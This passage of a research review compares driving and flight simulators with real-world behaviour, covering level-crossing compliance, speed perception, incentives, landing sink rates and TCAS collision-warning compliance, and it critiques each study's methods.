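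Mao and colleagues conclude that the simulator has relative validity for lane changes because simulated and real values were related in a largely consistent way. This is a looser standard than requiring a change of condition to have the same effect in both settings. They also warn that the simulator may not reproduce the most hazardous situations on the real road, where drivers more often accepted small gaps and took a long time to change lanes. Estimates from this simulator of how often drivers accept small gaps would probably be too low, at least partly because its traffic offered so few of them.

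## Stopping, signals and crash patterns: when the simulator shows too little risk

Drivers in the Israeli simulator left less room when overtaking than drivers on Spanish roads, but simulators can also make people look safer than they are. Several studies have found this at level crossings, where a road and a railway cross at the same height. Active crossings have lights or barriers that warn of an approaching train, while passive crossings have only fixed signs.

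### Stop signs at railway crossings

Larue, Wullems and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of a Driving Simulator Study on Driver Behavior*, collected 916 observations over three months at a passive railway crossing near Brisbane, Australia. They then had 54 people drive through a copy of the crossing in an advanced simulator. Few trains use the real crossing, and drivers who know this may not bother to stop. The researchers therefore let participants get used to the simulated crossing, hoping to make them equally complacent.

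*Using driving simulation to understand driver complacency at passive rail level crossings* (2018) reports that full stops and near-stops were less common on the real road than in the simulator, and that a much larger share of real-road drivers did not try to stop. Drivers slowed down in a similar pattern in both settings. Larue and colleagues concluded that the simulator had relative validity for stopping and approach speed.

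That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because drivers in almost any working simulator would slow down as they approached a stop sign. The study also covered only one crossing with one set of signs, so it could not test whether changing a sign has the same effect in the simulator as on the road. The researchers nevertheless recommend simulators for studying new safety measures at such crossings.

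Tey, Ferreira and Wallace (2011), in *Measuring Driver Responses at Railway Level Crossings*, compared how drivers responded to stop signs and flashing lights. They used a hidden camera to film real crossings in or near Brisbane, and analyzed 66 vehicles at a stop sign and 27 at flashing lights. They also had 24 volunteers drive through both kinds of crossing in a fixed-base simulator.

| Measure | Setting | Stop sign | Flashing lights |
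|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who stopped | Road | 41% | 70% |
| Drivers who stopped | Simulator | 74% | 100% |
| Average distance from the line at final braking | Road | 16.5 m | 28.5 m |
| Average distance from the line at final braking | Simulator | 21.0 m | 36.9 m |

Compliance, the share of drivers who stop when they should, was about 30 percentage points too high in the simulator for both warnings. This is close to a constant offset, S = R + a. The braking distances fit a constant ratio better, S = cR, with c about 1.3. The two measures therefore need different kinds of correction, even within this experiment.

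On the road, three in ten drivers ignored the flashing lights, but every simulator driver stopped for them. With stopping already at 100 percent, the simulator could not have shown any benefit from adding a barrier or making the lights brighter.

The results look worse when counted as violations. Based on the road data, replacing the sign with lights would roughly halve the violation rate, from 59 to 30 percent, but based on the simulator data it would cut the rate from 26 percent to zero. Both estimates are rough. The road figure for the lights comes from eight violations among 27 vehicles, so the true rate could plausibly be from 14 to 50 percent. Besides having different warnings, the two real crossings were on different kinds of road, one a quiet rural road and the other a major local street.

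### Why compliance may be too high

Tey and colleagues suggest that some participants treated the simulator drive as a test. *To stop or not to stop* (Beanland, Salmon and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence that this can happen in a real car too. In that study, 22 local people drove an instrumented car around Bendigo, Australia, with two researchers on board. The drivers did not know the study was about railway crossings. Each driver reached a crossing with a stop sign three times, and no trains came.

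Drivers in the instrumented car stopped completely 59 percent of the time, slowed to below 10 km/h without stopping 27 percent of the time, and went through faster than that 14 percent of the time. In earlier studies that Beanland and colleagues reviewed, 12 to 43 percent of drivers stopped when researchers observed ordinary traffic, compared with 44 to 74 percent in simulators. The rate in the instrumented car was therefore closer to the simulator rates than to those in ordinary traffic, although the car and the danger were real. This suggests that much of the excess compliance comes from taking part in a study, and that better simulator equipment would not remove it.

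The comparison has weaknesses because the sites were in different places and some studies counted only drivers who met an approaching train. Among those studies, compliance was 43 percent in a field study in Serbia and 44 percent in a simulator study in Australia. The results also depend on how a stop is defined. Two of the Bendigo drivers rolled over the crossing at about 4 and 7 km/h and believed they had stopped.

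Beanland and colleagues offer two explanations that could apply to any experiment. Volunteers may be more conscientious than other drivers, and they know researchers are recording them. Their study cannot separate the two. A third explanation is that Australia allows stop signs only at crossings with a restricted view, which may make drivers take them more seriously. This rule cannot explain why Tey and colleagues found such different compliance on the road and in the simulator, since both samples were Australian.

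A field experiment isolates the effect of observation better. Larue and Naweed (2021), in *Evaluating the effects of automated monitoring on driver non-compliance*, studied active crossings before and after the introduction of a conspicuous monitoring system. Nobody used it to enforce the rules, but the violation rate fell by 36 percent, from 13.4 to 8.6 percent. The same proportional reduction at the stop sign that Tey and colleagues filmed would lower violations from 59 to 38 percent, still well above the 26 percent in their simulator. A researcher in the room may influence drivers more than a camera by the road, but other causes probably contribute to the gap.

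Familiarity with a crossing may be one reason drivers take more risks on the road than in a simulator. Two Bendigo drivers who deliberately ignored a stop sign explained that trains were rare in the area, and one had never had to stop at a crossing. Tey and colleagues cite an Australian study in which 85 percent of people killed at level crossings lived locally. This does not prove that familiarity is dangerous, because local people probably make most of the trips. Volunteers have no such history with a simulated crossing, and a few practice drives may not have the same effect as years of seeing no trains.

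Some drivers break rules by mistake. Three of the five Bendigo drivers interviewed about failing to stop had not noticed the sign. They had been looking at other things, such as the gravel road or the junction just beyond the tracks. If a simulated scene contains fewer distractions, more people will see the sign and stop, even if they are just as willing to take risks as they are on the road.

None of these studies varied observation and familiarity separately. To vary observation, researchers could secretly film volunteers on their ordinary trips over a crossing, then compare this with how the same volunteers drive over it with researchers in the car. They could vary familiarity by having local drivers and drivers new to the crossing drive the same simulation of it.

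Field measurements of violation rates also depend on the method used. *Toward Automated Enforcement at Active Level Crossings in Australia* (2016) describes a crossing where people on site counted violations for two days and automatic equipment recorded them for a month and a half. The equipment recorded a disproportionately lower rate of violations, although the researchers had installed it unobtrusively.

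### Less careful in the simulator

A study for the US Federal Railroad Administration found the opposite error. Lautala, Jeon and colleagues (2020), in *Driver Behavior at Highway-Rail Grade Crossings Using NDS and Driving Simulators*, used recordings from a project that had fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of about 3,500 ordinary drivers. They scored 9,128 drives over 286 level crossings, giving one point each for looking left, looking right and slowing by at least 10 percent. The average score was 1.4 out of 3.

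They then rebuilt two active crossings in a simulator and tested students, keeping usable data from 48. The warning signals were usually off, so the scores measured caution more than obedience. These averages come from the published distributions of scores:

| Crossing | Road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and flashing lights | 1.22 | 0.58 |
| Flashing lights only | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| All drives over both | 0.80 | 0.61 |

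The simulator drivers were less careful overall. The simulator also did not reproduce the higher score at the gated crossing, so it seems to have neither absolute nor relative validity for this measure.

The wider road data make the second failure less certain. Across all the crossings in the study, those with gates averaged 1.38 points and those with only lights 1.40, so gates seem to have little effect on caution in general, as the simulator showed. The two real crossings may have differed because of their surroundings or the people who used them. The score at the gated one comes from only 51 drives, and without that crossing the gap between simulator and road nearly disappears.

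The students were also younger than the road drivers, with an average age of 20 rather than 42. The researchers judged head movements from video in the simulator but used automatic tracking on the road. They told the first group of students to ignore the speedometer, and these students drove at around 80 mph on a road with a real limit of 45 mph.

In a survey afterward, roughly half the participants reported little or no difference between their driving in the simulator and on the road. Fourteen said they had driven less cautiously because there were no consequences, and seven said they had driven more cautiously because researchers were monitoring them. If these opposite effects balanced out, the average would match the road even though many individuals were driving differently.

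### Surrogate measures and crash records

Crashes are too rare for most experiments to measure directly. Lautala and colleagues report 18,289 collisions at US level crossings from 2008 to 2017, and about 212,000 crossings in operation in 2015, an average of one collision per crossing every 116 years. Researchers therefore measure more common events or behaviors that they expect to be linked to crashes, such as hard braking, following too closely or running a red light. These surrogate safety measures also include time to collision.

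The link between caution scores and crashes needs testing. In the railroad study, the 15 crossings with recent collisions had almost the same average caution score as the whole sample. Fifteen crossings are too few to show that caution is unrelated to collisions, but the result does not support using the score to identify dangerous crossings.

Abdel-Aty, Yan and colleagues (2006), in *Using the UCF Driving Simulator as a Test Bed*, compared surrogate measures with police crash records. In the University of Central Florida's simulator, they recreated a junction with traffic lights that had one of the highest crash counts in Central Florida, and about 60 people drove through it.

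Average speeds in the simulator were within 2.5 mph (4 km/h) of real speeds on all four approaches, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The match is less certain on the westbound approach, where simulator speeds could have been about 0 to 5 mph too fast (95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures). Speeds also varied more in the simulator on the two faster approaches.

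For the surrogate measures, the researchers chose one right-turn lane where police had recorded 16 rear-end crashes and another where they had recorded two. Drivers at this junction may turn right on a red light but must stop first. In some scenarios the participant led the line of cars, and in others followed a car that suddenly braked.

| Measure in the simulator | Lane with 16 crashes | Lane with 2 crashes |
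|---|---|---|
| Turned on red without stopping | 82% | 58% |
| Average deceleration | 1.8 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| Average speed at the stop line | 18.4 km/h | 14.7 km/h |
| Average following distance | 30.2 m | 35.6 m |
| Hit the car ahead when it braked | 15% | 3% |

All five measures showed higher risk in the lane with more crashes. Results from a separate test of traffic going straight ahead also matched the police records. When the light turned yellow as drivers were 90 meters from the stop line, 37 percent kept going on an approach with many crashes, compared with 13 percent on an approach with few.

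This is good evidence that the simulator can distinguish a very dangerous lane from a fairly safe one, but weaker evidence that it could rank lanes with similar records, because the researchers compared only extremes. The five measures are also related, so they are not five independent confirmations.

The simulator did not show how much more dangerous the worse lane was. Police had recorded eight times as many crashes there, but the surrogate measures differed by factors of only 1.2 to 4.6. The researchers did not record these behaviors at the real junction, so nobody can tell whether 82 percent is too high or too low. They told participants to obey traffic laws, which may have reduced violations.

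The 15 percent in the last row is not a crash rate, because the researchers staged the emergency. The car ahead was traveling at 30 mph when it braked at about two-thirds of the acceleration of gravity, 50 meters before the stop line. A real crash rate also depends on how often such emergencies happen:

crashes per turn = emergencies per turn × crashes per emergency

If the car ahead brakes this hard once in every 100,000 real turns, the simulator's figure of 0.15 crashes per emergency would mean 1.5 crashes of this kind per million turns. If it happens once in every 10,000 turns, there would be 15. The simulator can estimate only the number of crashes per emergency, and that estimate may be wrong if people follow more closely when they cannot get hurt, or if they have learned to expect an emergency. The frequency of emergencies has to be measured in real traffic.

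If researchers waited for crashes instead of staging emergencies, they would need an average of nearly 700,000 simulated turns to observe one, at a rate of 1.5 crashes per million turns. The timing of that crash would still depend on how they had programmed the other cars.

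## Why simulator behavior differs in level

Simulated and real behavior differ partly because of how researchers set up an experiment, including the traffic they script and the observer they put in the car. Two other explanations concern the simulator itself. The perceptual explanation is that drivers misjudge their speed because a simulator gives them weaker cues. The picture may cover too little of their view, and they feel little or no motion. The motivational explanation is that drivers have less reason to hold back because nobody can get hurt or fined.

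Either could make people drive 10 km/h too fast, so the size of the error doesn't reveal its cause. But the two explanations make different predictions about what would change it:

| Change to the simulated drive | If drivers misjudge their speed | If drivers have too little to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncover the speedometer | Error shrinks | Error stays |
| Improve the picture | Error shrinks | Error stays |
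| Fine drivers for speeding or crashing | Error stays | Error shrinks |
| Reward drivers for arriving early | Error stays | Error grows |

These predictions are only approximate. Drivers who cannot judge their speed may slow down to avoid a fine, so a fine could reduce a perceptual error. Missing motion fits both explanations, because the sideways push a driver feels on a real bend is a cue to speed and is also unpleasant enough to discourage going faster. At 60 km/h on a bend with a radius of 100 meters, the push is more than a quarter of the driver's weight.

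### Misjudging speed

Suppose a simulated road at 80 km/h looks the way a real road does at 72. Drivers who want to drive at 80 and have no speedometer will accelerate until the view looks right, at about 89 km/h. Researchers can measure this error by covering the speedometer and asking people to reach a particular speed.

*Speed perception and actual speed in a driving simulator and real world* reports such a test at Qatar University. The 35 participants drove a real car on an expressway and a local road in Doha, and drove copies of both roads in a fixed-base simulator. An experimenter asked for a speed, and the driver said "now" or "yes" on reaching it. They did this with the speedometer covered and then with it visible. These are the average speeds in km/h:

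| Requested speed | Covered, road | Covered, simulator | Visible, road | Visible, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.5 | 57.4 | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| 70 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| 80 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| 100 | 94.0 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 98.0 |

With the speedometer covered, people drove on average about 2 km/h faster in the simulator than on the road. None of the four differences was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the simulator had absolute validity for perceived speed. The true average difference could still be larger. At a requested 50 km/h, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 8 km/h (calculated from the published figures). The difference also varied widely between drivers. At a requested 100 km/h, one drove 39 km/h slower in the simulator than on the road, and another drove 34 km/h faster.

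If misjudged speed had caused the small average gap, uncovering the speedometer should have removed it, but a gap of about 3 km/h remained. One possible reason is that speedometers in real cars often read slightly high. The researchers measured real speeds by GPS, so a driver who held the needle at 50 km/h might have been recorded at 48 or 49.

In a second experiment, 59 people drove a simulated copy of Doha's Corniche road at whatever speed they liked. They averaged 78 to 83 km/h at four points where sensors on the real road had recorded averages of 66 to 71, a difference of 11 to 12 km/h at every point. The researchers suggest that participants underestimated their speed, and cite Bella's view that simulators lack risk and sideways acceleration.

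Misjudged speed probably explains only a small part of this gap. Participants in the first experiment, asked to drive at 70 km/h with the speedometer covered, went only 3 km/h faster in the simulator than on the road (the upper confidence limit was about 7.5 km/h). The lack of danger could explain some of the rest. But the road data came from other drivers, two to four years earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that the traffic and road layout may have changed.

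A badly adjusted picture can cause a much larger error. Hussain, Almallah and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the geometric field of view on drivers' speed perception*, used the same simulator to vary the geometric field of view, the angle of the scene that the software draws. The screens filled 135 degrees of the driver's view, and the software drew either 135 degrees of the scene, which looked natural, or only 60 degrees, which looked zoomed in. Again, 36 people tried to reach 50, 70, 80 and 100 km/h without a speedometer.

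Drivers in a simulator study by Hussain and colleagues went 24 to 29 km/h faster when the picture was zoomed in. Neither condition involved real danger, so the absence of danger cannot explain the difference. Hussain and colleagues suggest that zooming in removes objects from the edges of the driver's view and makes the remaining ones seem to move more slowly. A laboratory could easily zoom in by mistake, because the software's manual recommends a 60-degree field of view for single-screen simulators, and someone who adds two more screens has to remember to change the setting.

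The experiment did not include real driving, so it does not show which picture produces realistic speeds. Hussain and colleagues did compare lane position in the simulator with published measurements from real roads, and the wider scene matched them more closely.

A simulator with a narrow screen may also produce more crashes than real driving would, even if people drive as carefully as they do on the road. *Are experienced drivers more likely than novice drivers to benefit from driving simulations with a wide field of view?* reports that both novice and experienced drivers were more likely to avoid simulated hazards when they had a wide view.

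### Having nothing to lose

The best evidence on the role of danger comes from *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* (Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues, 2021), an experiment at the French carmaker Groupe PSA. Twenty-eight people drove a real car around a test track and, a few weeks later, drove a copy of the track in a moving-base simulator. Another 13 people drove only in the simulator. Everyone drove ten laps of about 1.5 km, following speed instructions from a recorded voice. Twice, when the instructed speed was 60 km/h, a one-meter gym ball rolled into their path without warning.

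On laps without the ball, speed, deceleration, heart rate, breathing and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) did not differ significantly between the simulator and the track. Only steering differed significantly, with drivers turning the wheel more in the simulator.

When the ball appeared, driving on the track and in the simulator no longer matched on some measures. The researchers averaged each measure over the half-minute around the event. Drivers on the track went about 6 km/h slower than on a lap without the ball, and about 7 km/h slower than the people who drove only in the simulator. They also turned the wheel more, by an average of 2.4 degrees, whereas drivers in the simulator showed no clear increase.

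The results for braking are less clear. Average deceleration increased by a similar amount in both settings, and the researchers conclude in their discussion that the type of vehicle did not affect braking, but they report in their abstract that braking was 20 percent more frequent in the simulator. Either way, drivers in the simulator did respond to the ball.

Stress differed most clearly between the track and the simulator. On the track, heart rate rose by about five beats a minute and skin conductance also increased, but neither rose in the simulator. One measure of arousal based on heartbeat rhythm increased in both settings after the first ball. Drivers in the simulator seem to have become more alert without becoming afraid.

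The 28 people who drove in both settings always used the simulator second, so the ball may have surprised them less there. To reduce this problem, Gemonet and colleagues presented the two sessions as unrelated studies. The 13 people who had never encountered the ball on the track also showed no stress reaction in the simulator, which suggests that familiarity was not the main reason for the lack of reaction. However, motion sickness was worse in the simulator and may have hidden a reaction.

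The lack of stress in the simulator fits the motivational explanation, but the experiment does not show that it caused the differences in driving. Drivers may have steered around the ball less because the simulator's steering felt different, as their steering on ordinary laps suggests. The ball was also a mild threat, and driving in the simulator and on the road might differ more if the danger on the road were serious.

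Asking people how real the simulator felt would not have revealed the problem. In the detailed results, the 28 drivers rated their feeling of being located in the track slightly higher for the simulated track than for the real one, although the abstract describes some ratings as lower in the simulator.

Crash counts can look like stronger evidence that people take more risks when crashing has no real consequences. *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* reports nine crashes in 144 simulated trials in which people followed another car. The researchers convert this to about 31,000 crashes per 100 million km, compared with about 170 accidents leading to insurance claims over the same distance in Finland in 2014. Their figure may be too low, because it implies that each trial was about 200 km long, and the trials were probably shorter.

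But the study was about driving with an intermittently blocked view, and the researchers had encouraged participants to follow closely. In pilot tests, people asked to keep the smallest possible gap often drove "like a racing game", with unrealistically hard acceleration. When asked to drive normally, people left very long gaps. Because changing the instructions could make driving either reckless or very cautious, the number of crashes is weak evidence of how these people drive on real roads.

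### Which errors can researchers correct?

A perceptual error may be stable enough to correct by calibration. In the field-of-view experiment, participants drove an average of 26 km/h faster with the zoomed-in picture than with the natural one. Subtracting 26 km/h would bring the group's average at each requested speed to within about 3 km/h of its average with the natural picture.

Researchers can also correct the displayed image. In *Geometric field of view manipulations affect perceived speed in driving simulators*, Diels and Parkes asked 16 drivers to reach four speeds with the speedometer covered, and varied how wide a scene the software drew. Drivers overshot the target speeds less when the scene was wider.

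In a second study, *Matching speed production in real and simulated driving environments* (2010), Diels and Parkes compared the simulator with a test track, using the same method in both. Drivers exceeded the target speed by 9 percent in the simulator and 4 percent on the track, so removing the whole 9 percent would have made simulated driving too slow. They calculated that the best setting was a scene 1.119 times as wide as the angle the screen filled. On a 210-degree screen, like the one in their first study, the software would have to draw a scene about 235 degrees wide.

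Correcting speed by changing the width of the scene may not work everywhere. Hussain and colleagues describe an experiment by Mourant and colleagues in which drivers judged 60 mph most accurately with a 55-degree scene but 30 mph most accurately with an 85-degree scene. In Hussain and colleagues' own experiment, the effect of the zoomed-in picture differed between people's first and second attempts. It also varied greatly from person to person, ranging from about 9 km/h slower to 84 km/h faster at a requested 100 km/h. Changing the width of the scene may also alter how far away things look, so correcting speed this way could introduce an error in the gaps people accept.

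A motivational error is harder to correct because it depends on what each driver stands to gain or lose. Suppose a driver takes a risk, such as overtaking in a short gap, whenever

G > p × L

where G is what the driver gains by taking it, p is the probability of a crash and L is how bad a crash would be for the driver. Let p be 1 in 1,000. If a driver would pay $10,000 to avoid a real crash and $100 to avoid the embarrassment of a simulated one, the risk is worth taking for a gain of more than $10 on the road but only 10 cents in the simulator.

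A driver with nothing to gain from overtaking will wait both in the simulator and on the road. A driver who values arriving sooner at $2 will overtake only in the simulator, and one who values it at $50 will overtake in both settings. Simulator behavior therefore differs from road behavior only for the second driver. A researcher who calibrated the simulator on people in no hurry would find no error to correct, and would then overestimate how often people in a slight hurry overtake on the road.

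A simulator may also remove the gain from taking a risk, because drivers in it have no real need to get to work on time. If the gain, G, falls more than the expected loss, p × L, people will take fewer risks than on the road. This may have happened with the optional lane changes in the simulated weaving section.

### Paying people to drive carefully

Drivers may be careless in a simulator because bad driving has no real consequences. Harvey and Burnett, in *The Development of Standard Protocols to Improve the Quality of Driving Simulator Research*, argue that money can stand in for those consequences. They planned to offer 40 drivers £10 in shopping vouchers and tell half of them that they would lose £1 for each driving violation, though everyone would actually receive the full amount. Half the drivers in each group would also get detailed instructions on good driving.

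*The influence of incentives and instructions on behaviour in driving simulator studies* (Harvey and Burnett, 2019) found that the threat of a penalty made people drive slightly slower. Neither the penalty nor the instructions made the simulator feel significantly more real. Nobody drove excessively fast even without a penalty, which left little room for improvement. Harvey and Burnett concluded that volunteers tend to be diligent whatever the incentives, and that differences in payment between studies do not matter much.

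In *Driver performance, rewards and motivation*, Lansdown and Saunders (2012) divided 36 people into groups that received no payment, a low payment or a medium payment for driving in a simulator. The unpaid drivers performed worse and felt more time pressure.

Larger penalties can also reduce crashes. *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* (Jackson, 1991) tested the idea that drivers adjust their behavior to keep risk at a level they accept, which depends on the costs and benefits of taking risks. Twenty-four people drove four ten-minute sessions in a simulator, with fines for speeding and for causing an accident. They caused fewer accidents when the fine for each was $2 than when it was 50 cents. Lowering the speed limit made little difference to the number of accidents, as the theory predicted.

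Jackson's result supports the motivational explanation, but it also means that a simulator's crash rate depends on the size of the fine, so researchers need some way to decide which fine is realistic. They may also have to keep the incentive in place throughout an experiment. *Information, assessment, or decision* notes that safer driving tends to disappear once incentives stop, and argues that speeding is more a problem of motivation than of ability.

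Rewarding the participants who have the fewest accidents could easily make people drive more carefully in a simulator than they do on the way to work. Some researchers have nevertheless assumed that a reward makes driving realistic. In *Behavior Evaluation Based on Electroencephalograph and Personality in a Simulated Driving Experiment*, researchers offered a free haircut and an expensive meal to the participants with the lowest accident rates so that people would drive as seriously as they normally do.

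None of these experiments appears to have compared drivers who faced rewards or penalties in a simulator with drivers on a real road. Some studies of incentives have a different purpose. *In-car usage-based insurance feedback strategies* (2016), for example, studied insurance that rewards safe driving by showing 30 young novice drivers the rewards they were earning as they drove. Such experiments can show that money changes behavior in a simulator, but not that it moves speeds or crash rates toward real levels. A fine for failing to stop would probably have increased the error at the simulated railway crossings where too many people already stopped.

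Researchers could test this directly by having the same people drive a real road and then a simulated copy of it under several fines. After finding the fine that made simulated speeds match real ones, they would need to try it on another road and another measure, such as the gaps in traffic that drivers accept. If each road or measure required a different fine, they would still need real-world data for every new task.

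## Flight simulators and pilots' risk-taking

No study appears to have given pilots the same risky choice in a simulator and in a real aircraft and compared what they did. Driving researchers can film drivers at a junction or put volunteers in an instrumented car, but aviation researchers cannot send pilots into a real storm to see who turns back. They instead check simulator behavior against accident records, questionnaires or data from routine flights.

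Accident records show which kinds of flying are dangerous, but they are a poor measure of pilots' risk-taking. Drinkwater, in *The link between attitude, risk perception, experience and behaviour*, reports that general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines, accounts for 93 percent of fatal accidents in Australia but only 55 percent of flight hours. If airlines account for the rest, general aviation has about 11 times as many fatal accidents per hour. But its pilots also tend to fly smaller aircraft, often alone, so the records cannot show how much of the difference is due to risky decisions rather than simpler equipment or a heavier workload.

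Accident records also leave out pilots who took a risk and landed safely. For example, a pilot who navigates by sight can quickly lose control after flying into cloud. Investigators study the pilots who crash this way, but nobody counts those who fly out safely. Researchers can measure how many pilots fly into cloud in a simulator, but they have no rate from real flights to compare it with. They therefore can't test whether the simulator reproduces how often pilots take this risk or how a change in conditions affects that rate.

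### Checking simulators against questionnaires

In *Understanding Risk-Taking Propensity*, Ebrahim, Molesworth and Molloy (2023) gave personality and risk questionnaires to 17 pilots and 100 members of the general population. The pilots also flew a low-level task in a simulator at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. The researchers measured risk by the lowest altitude each pilot reached. Pilots flying by sight must stay at least 500 feet (about 150 meters) above unpopulated areas, and the researchers counted lower flying as riskier.

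The pilots scored higher than the general population on seeking thrills and adventure. Their self-rated attitude to risk and their openness to experience together accounted for 64 percent of the variation in their risky flying. But pilots who scored as more risk-prone flew higher, which was less risky, the opposite of what one might expect. Ebrahim and colleagues note that a few studies of dangerous sports and safety-critical jobs have found the same reversal.

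The 64 percent figure is probably too high. The questionnaires produced many scores, and in a sample of 17 pilots, some will correlate with flying behavior by chance. By a rough calculation, the best two of ten unrelated scores would typically account for more than a third of the variation.

Even if the reversal is real, it has several possible explanations. Pilots who enjoy risk may have learned to manage it carefully. The questionnaires may measure something that has little to do with flying. Or the simulator may have changed how the pilots behaved, for example because they had just answered questions about risk and wanted to look responsible. Nobody measured how low these 17 pilots fly in a real aircraft, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

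The result may also be specific to low flying. *Examining the Validity of Traditional Risky Flight Behavioral Measures* (Drinkwater and Molesworth, 2011) criticizes the usual practice of testing questionnaires against a single simulated flight with a constant level of risk. The study examined whether the usual predictors, such as age, flight experience, attitudes and risk perception, applied across several risky flying activities. Only risk perception, meaning how dangerous a pilot judges a situation to be, was reliable.

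Drinkwater reached a similar conclusion in a thesis that used two questionnaires and a simulated high-risk flight. Risk perception predicted how well pilots managed the risk, but attitude and experience did not. The sample was fairly small and included only general aviation and trainee pilots, so the result may not apply to airline crews.

These studies test whether a questionnaire predicts behavior in a simulator, not whether the simulator matches real flight. If every pilot flew 200 feet lower in the simulator than in a real aircraft, a questionnaire would predict their altitudes equally well in both, even though more pilots might break the 500-foot rule in the simulator.

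### Touchdown sink rate

Landing offers a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure it in both the simulator and the aircraft. A high sink rate, or speed of descent, at touchdown means a hard landing. *An Analysis of Airline Landing Flare Data* (Heffley, Schulman and Clement, 1982) reports on 32 experienced airline pilots who were learning to fly the DC-10, a large passenger jet. Nineteen had practiced landing it only in a moving-base simulator at United Airlines' training center in Denver, and the other 13 had also practiced in the aircraft. All 32 then landed a real DC-10 on a check flight, and the researchers had data on up to three landings per pilot.

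The researchers treated a touchdown sink rate of about 5 feet per second (1.5 meters per second) or less as good. The DC-10's design limit was 10. They divided the 19 simulator-trained pilots into three groups by how they landed the real aircraft:

| Landings in the real aircraft | Typical sink rate in the simulator | Change in the real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently good | 6 to 7 ft/s | Much softer |
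| Hard at first, then good | 6 to 7 ft/s | Slightly softer |
| Inconsistent | 6 to 7 ft/s | About the same |

The nine pilots in the top row landed much more softly in the aircraft than in the simulator, so the simulator did not reproduce how hard they landed. It also did not predict which pilots would land hard, so it failed to rank them as well. On this basis alone, Heffley and colleagues concluded that the simulator's validity was poor. They did not test whether a change of conditions, such as a crosswind, had the same effect in the simulator and the aircraft.

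The pilots always flew the simulator first, so some of the improvement may reflect practice. The researchers also selected the best group for its performance in the aircraft, so it was bound to do well there. But practice cannot easily explain all the differences in technique. In the aircraft, many pilots briefly steepened their descent before raising the nose to land, apparently to touch down closer to the start of the runway. They showed little sign of doing this in the simulator, where they also responded more slowly when it was time to slow the descent.

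Heffley and colleagues could not identify the cause of the slower response. They suggested that pilots might have had trouble judging height near the ground, or that the simulator's picture or calculations might have lagged. The simulator's display showed a night scene only 48 degrees wide, so the results may not apply to modern simulators.

This is the closest aviation comparison to the driving studies that tested the same people in a simulator and on the road, but it measures skill, because a pilot who lands hard has usually misjudged the landing rather than chosen to take a risk.

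### Responding to collision warnings

Pilots have more of a choice when responding to TCAS, an onboard system that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision threatens. Pilots should promptly follow these instructions, known as resolution advisories, but some decide not to. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, and the airline association IATA, pilots reported not following 15 percent of advisories. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, the main reason, given in 45 percent of these cases, was that they could see the other aircraft.

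Radar data show lower compliance. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analyzed 12 months of radar data from busy European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and assessed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. *What's Going On Up There?*, an article by Drozdowski and Michalski about the research, reports that pilots followed only 38 percent of these advisories and ignored or did the opposite of 58 percent. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still not flying almost a third of advisories correctly.

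In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) had airline pilots fly in simulated traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth, under the direction of an air traffic controller. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgment. The pilots complied fully with the advisories in 68 percent of runs. On average, they were in compliance for 96.6 percent of the time an advisory lasted.

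| Setting | What counts as following an advisory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real flights, radar | Correct response after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Real flights, radar | Correct response after 12 seconds | About two-thirds |
| Real flights, survey | Pilots' own reports | About 85% |
| Simulator | Full compliance during a run | 68% |
| Simulator | Share of the advisory's duration in compliance | 96.6% |

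The simulator either overestimates compliance by 30 percentage points or matches real flight almost exactly, depending on which rows one compares. A 30-point gap would resemble the result at the Brisbane stop sign, where too many people stopped in the simulator, but much of the gap may come from the 8-second deadline.

The standard assumption is that a pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Suppose an aircraft is flying level when the system tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second squared, so the total time needed is

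5 + 25 / 8 ≈ 8.1 seconds

A pilot who responds exactly as expected will narrowly miss the 8-second deadline. If the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the system tells the pilot to climb at the same rate, the change takes more than 11 seconds. At 8 seconds the aircraft will still be descending slightly, so the pilot could appear to be disobeying. According to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), aircraft moved in the opposite direction in 34 percent of cases. Some of their pilots may have been reversing a descent as fast as anyone could expect.

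Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. They still found that pilots often failed to follow advisories correctly. However, the radar data update only every 4 seconds, and the exact moment of an advisory is uncertain.

Other differences would remain even if researchers scored the simulator and radar data the same way. The radar data include cargo, business and military flights, whose pilots generally complied less than airline pilots. The simulator study used only airline pilots, so one would expect higher compliance there even if the simulator did not affect behavior. The aircraft, airspace and mix of advisories also differed.

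Pilots in the simulator knew that researchers were studying them. No researcher observes airline pilots on a real flight, but their airline may later examine the flight recording. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* urges airlines to use these recordings to check how pilots respond to advisories.

Pilots may also respond faster in an experiment on air traffic because they have good reason to expect an advisory, which is rare in ordinary flying. The radar study recorded 1,256 initial advisories, or about one for every 7,000 flight hours, before the researchers excluded the shortest ones. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years.

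These figures therefore allow only a crude comparison of levels. They can't be used to test whether conditions have the same effects in the simulator and in flight. Pritchett and Fleming did compare conditions within their simulator. When the system could carry out advisories automatically, the rate of full compliance rose. But in crossing climbs, where one aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude, the share of time in compliance fell sharply. An airline that relied on only one of these measures could reach the wrong conclusion about automation.

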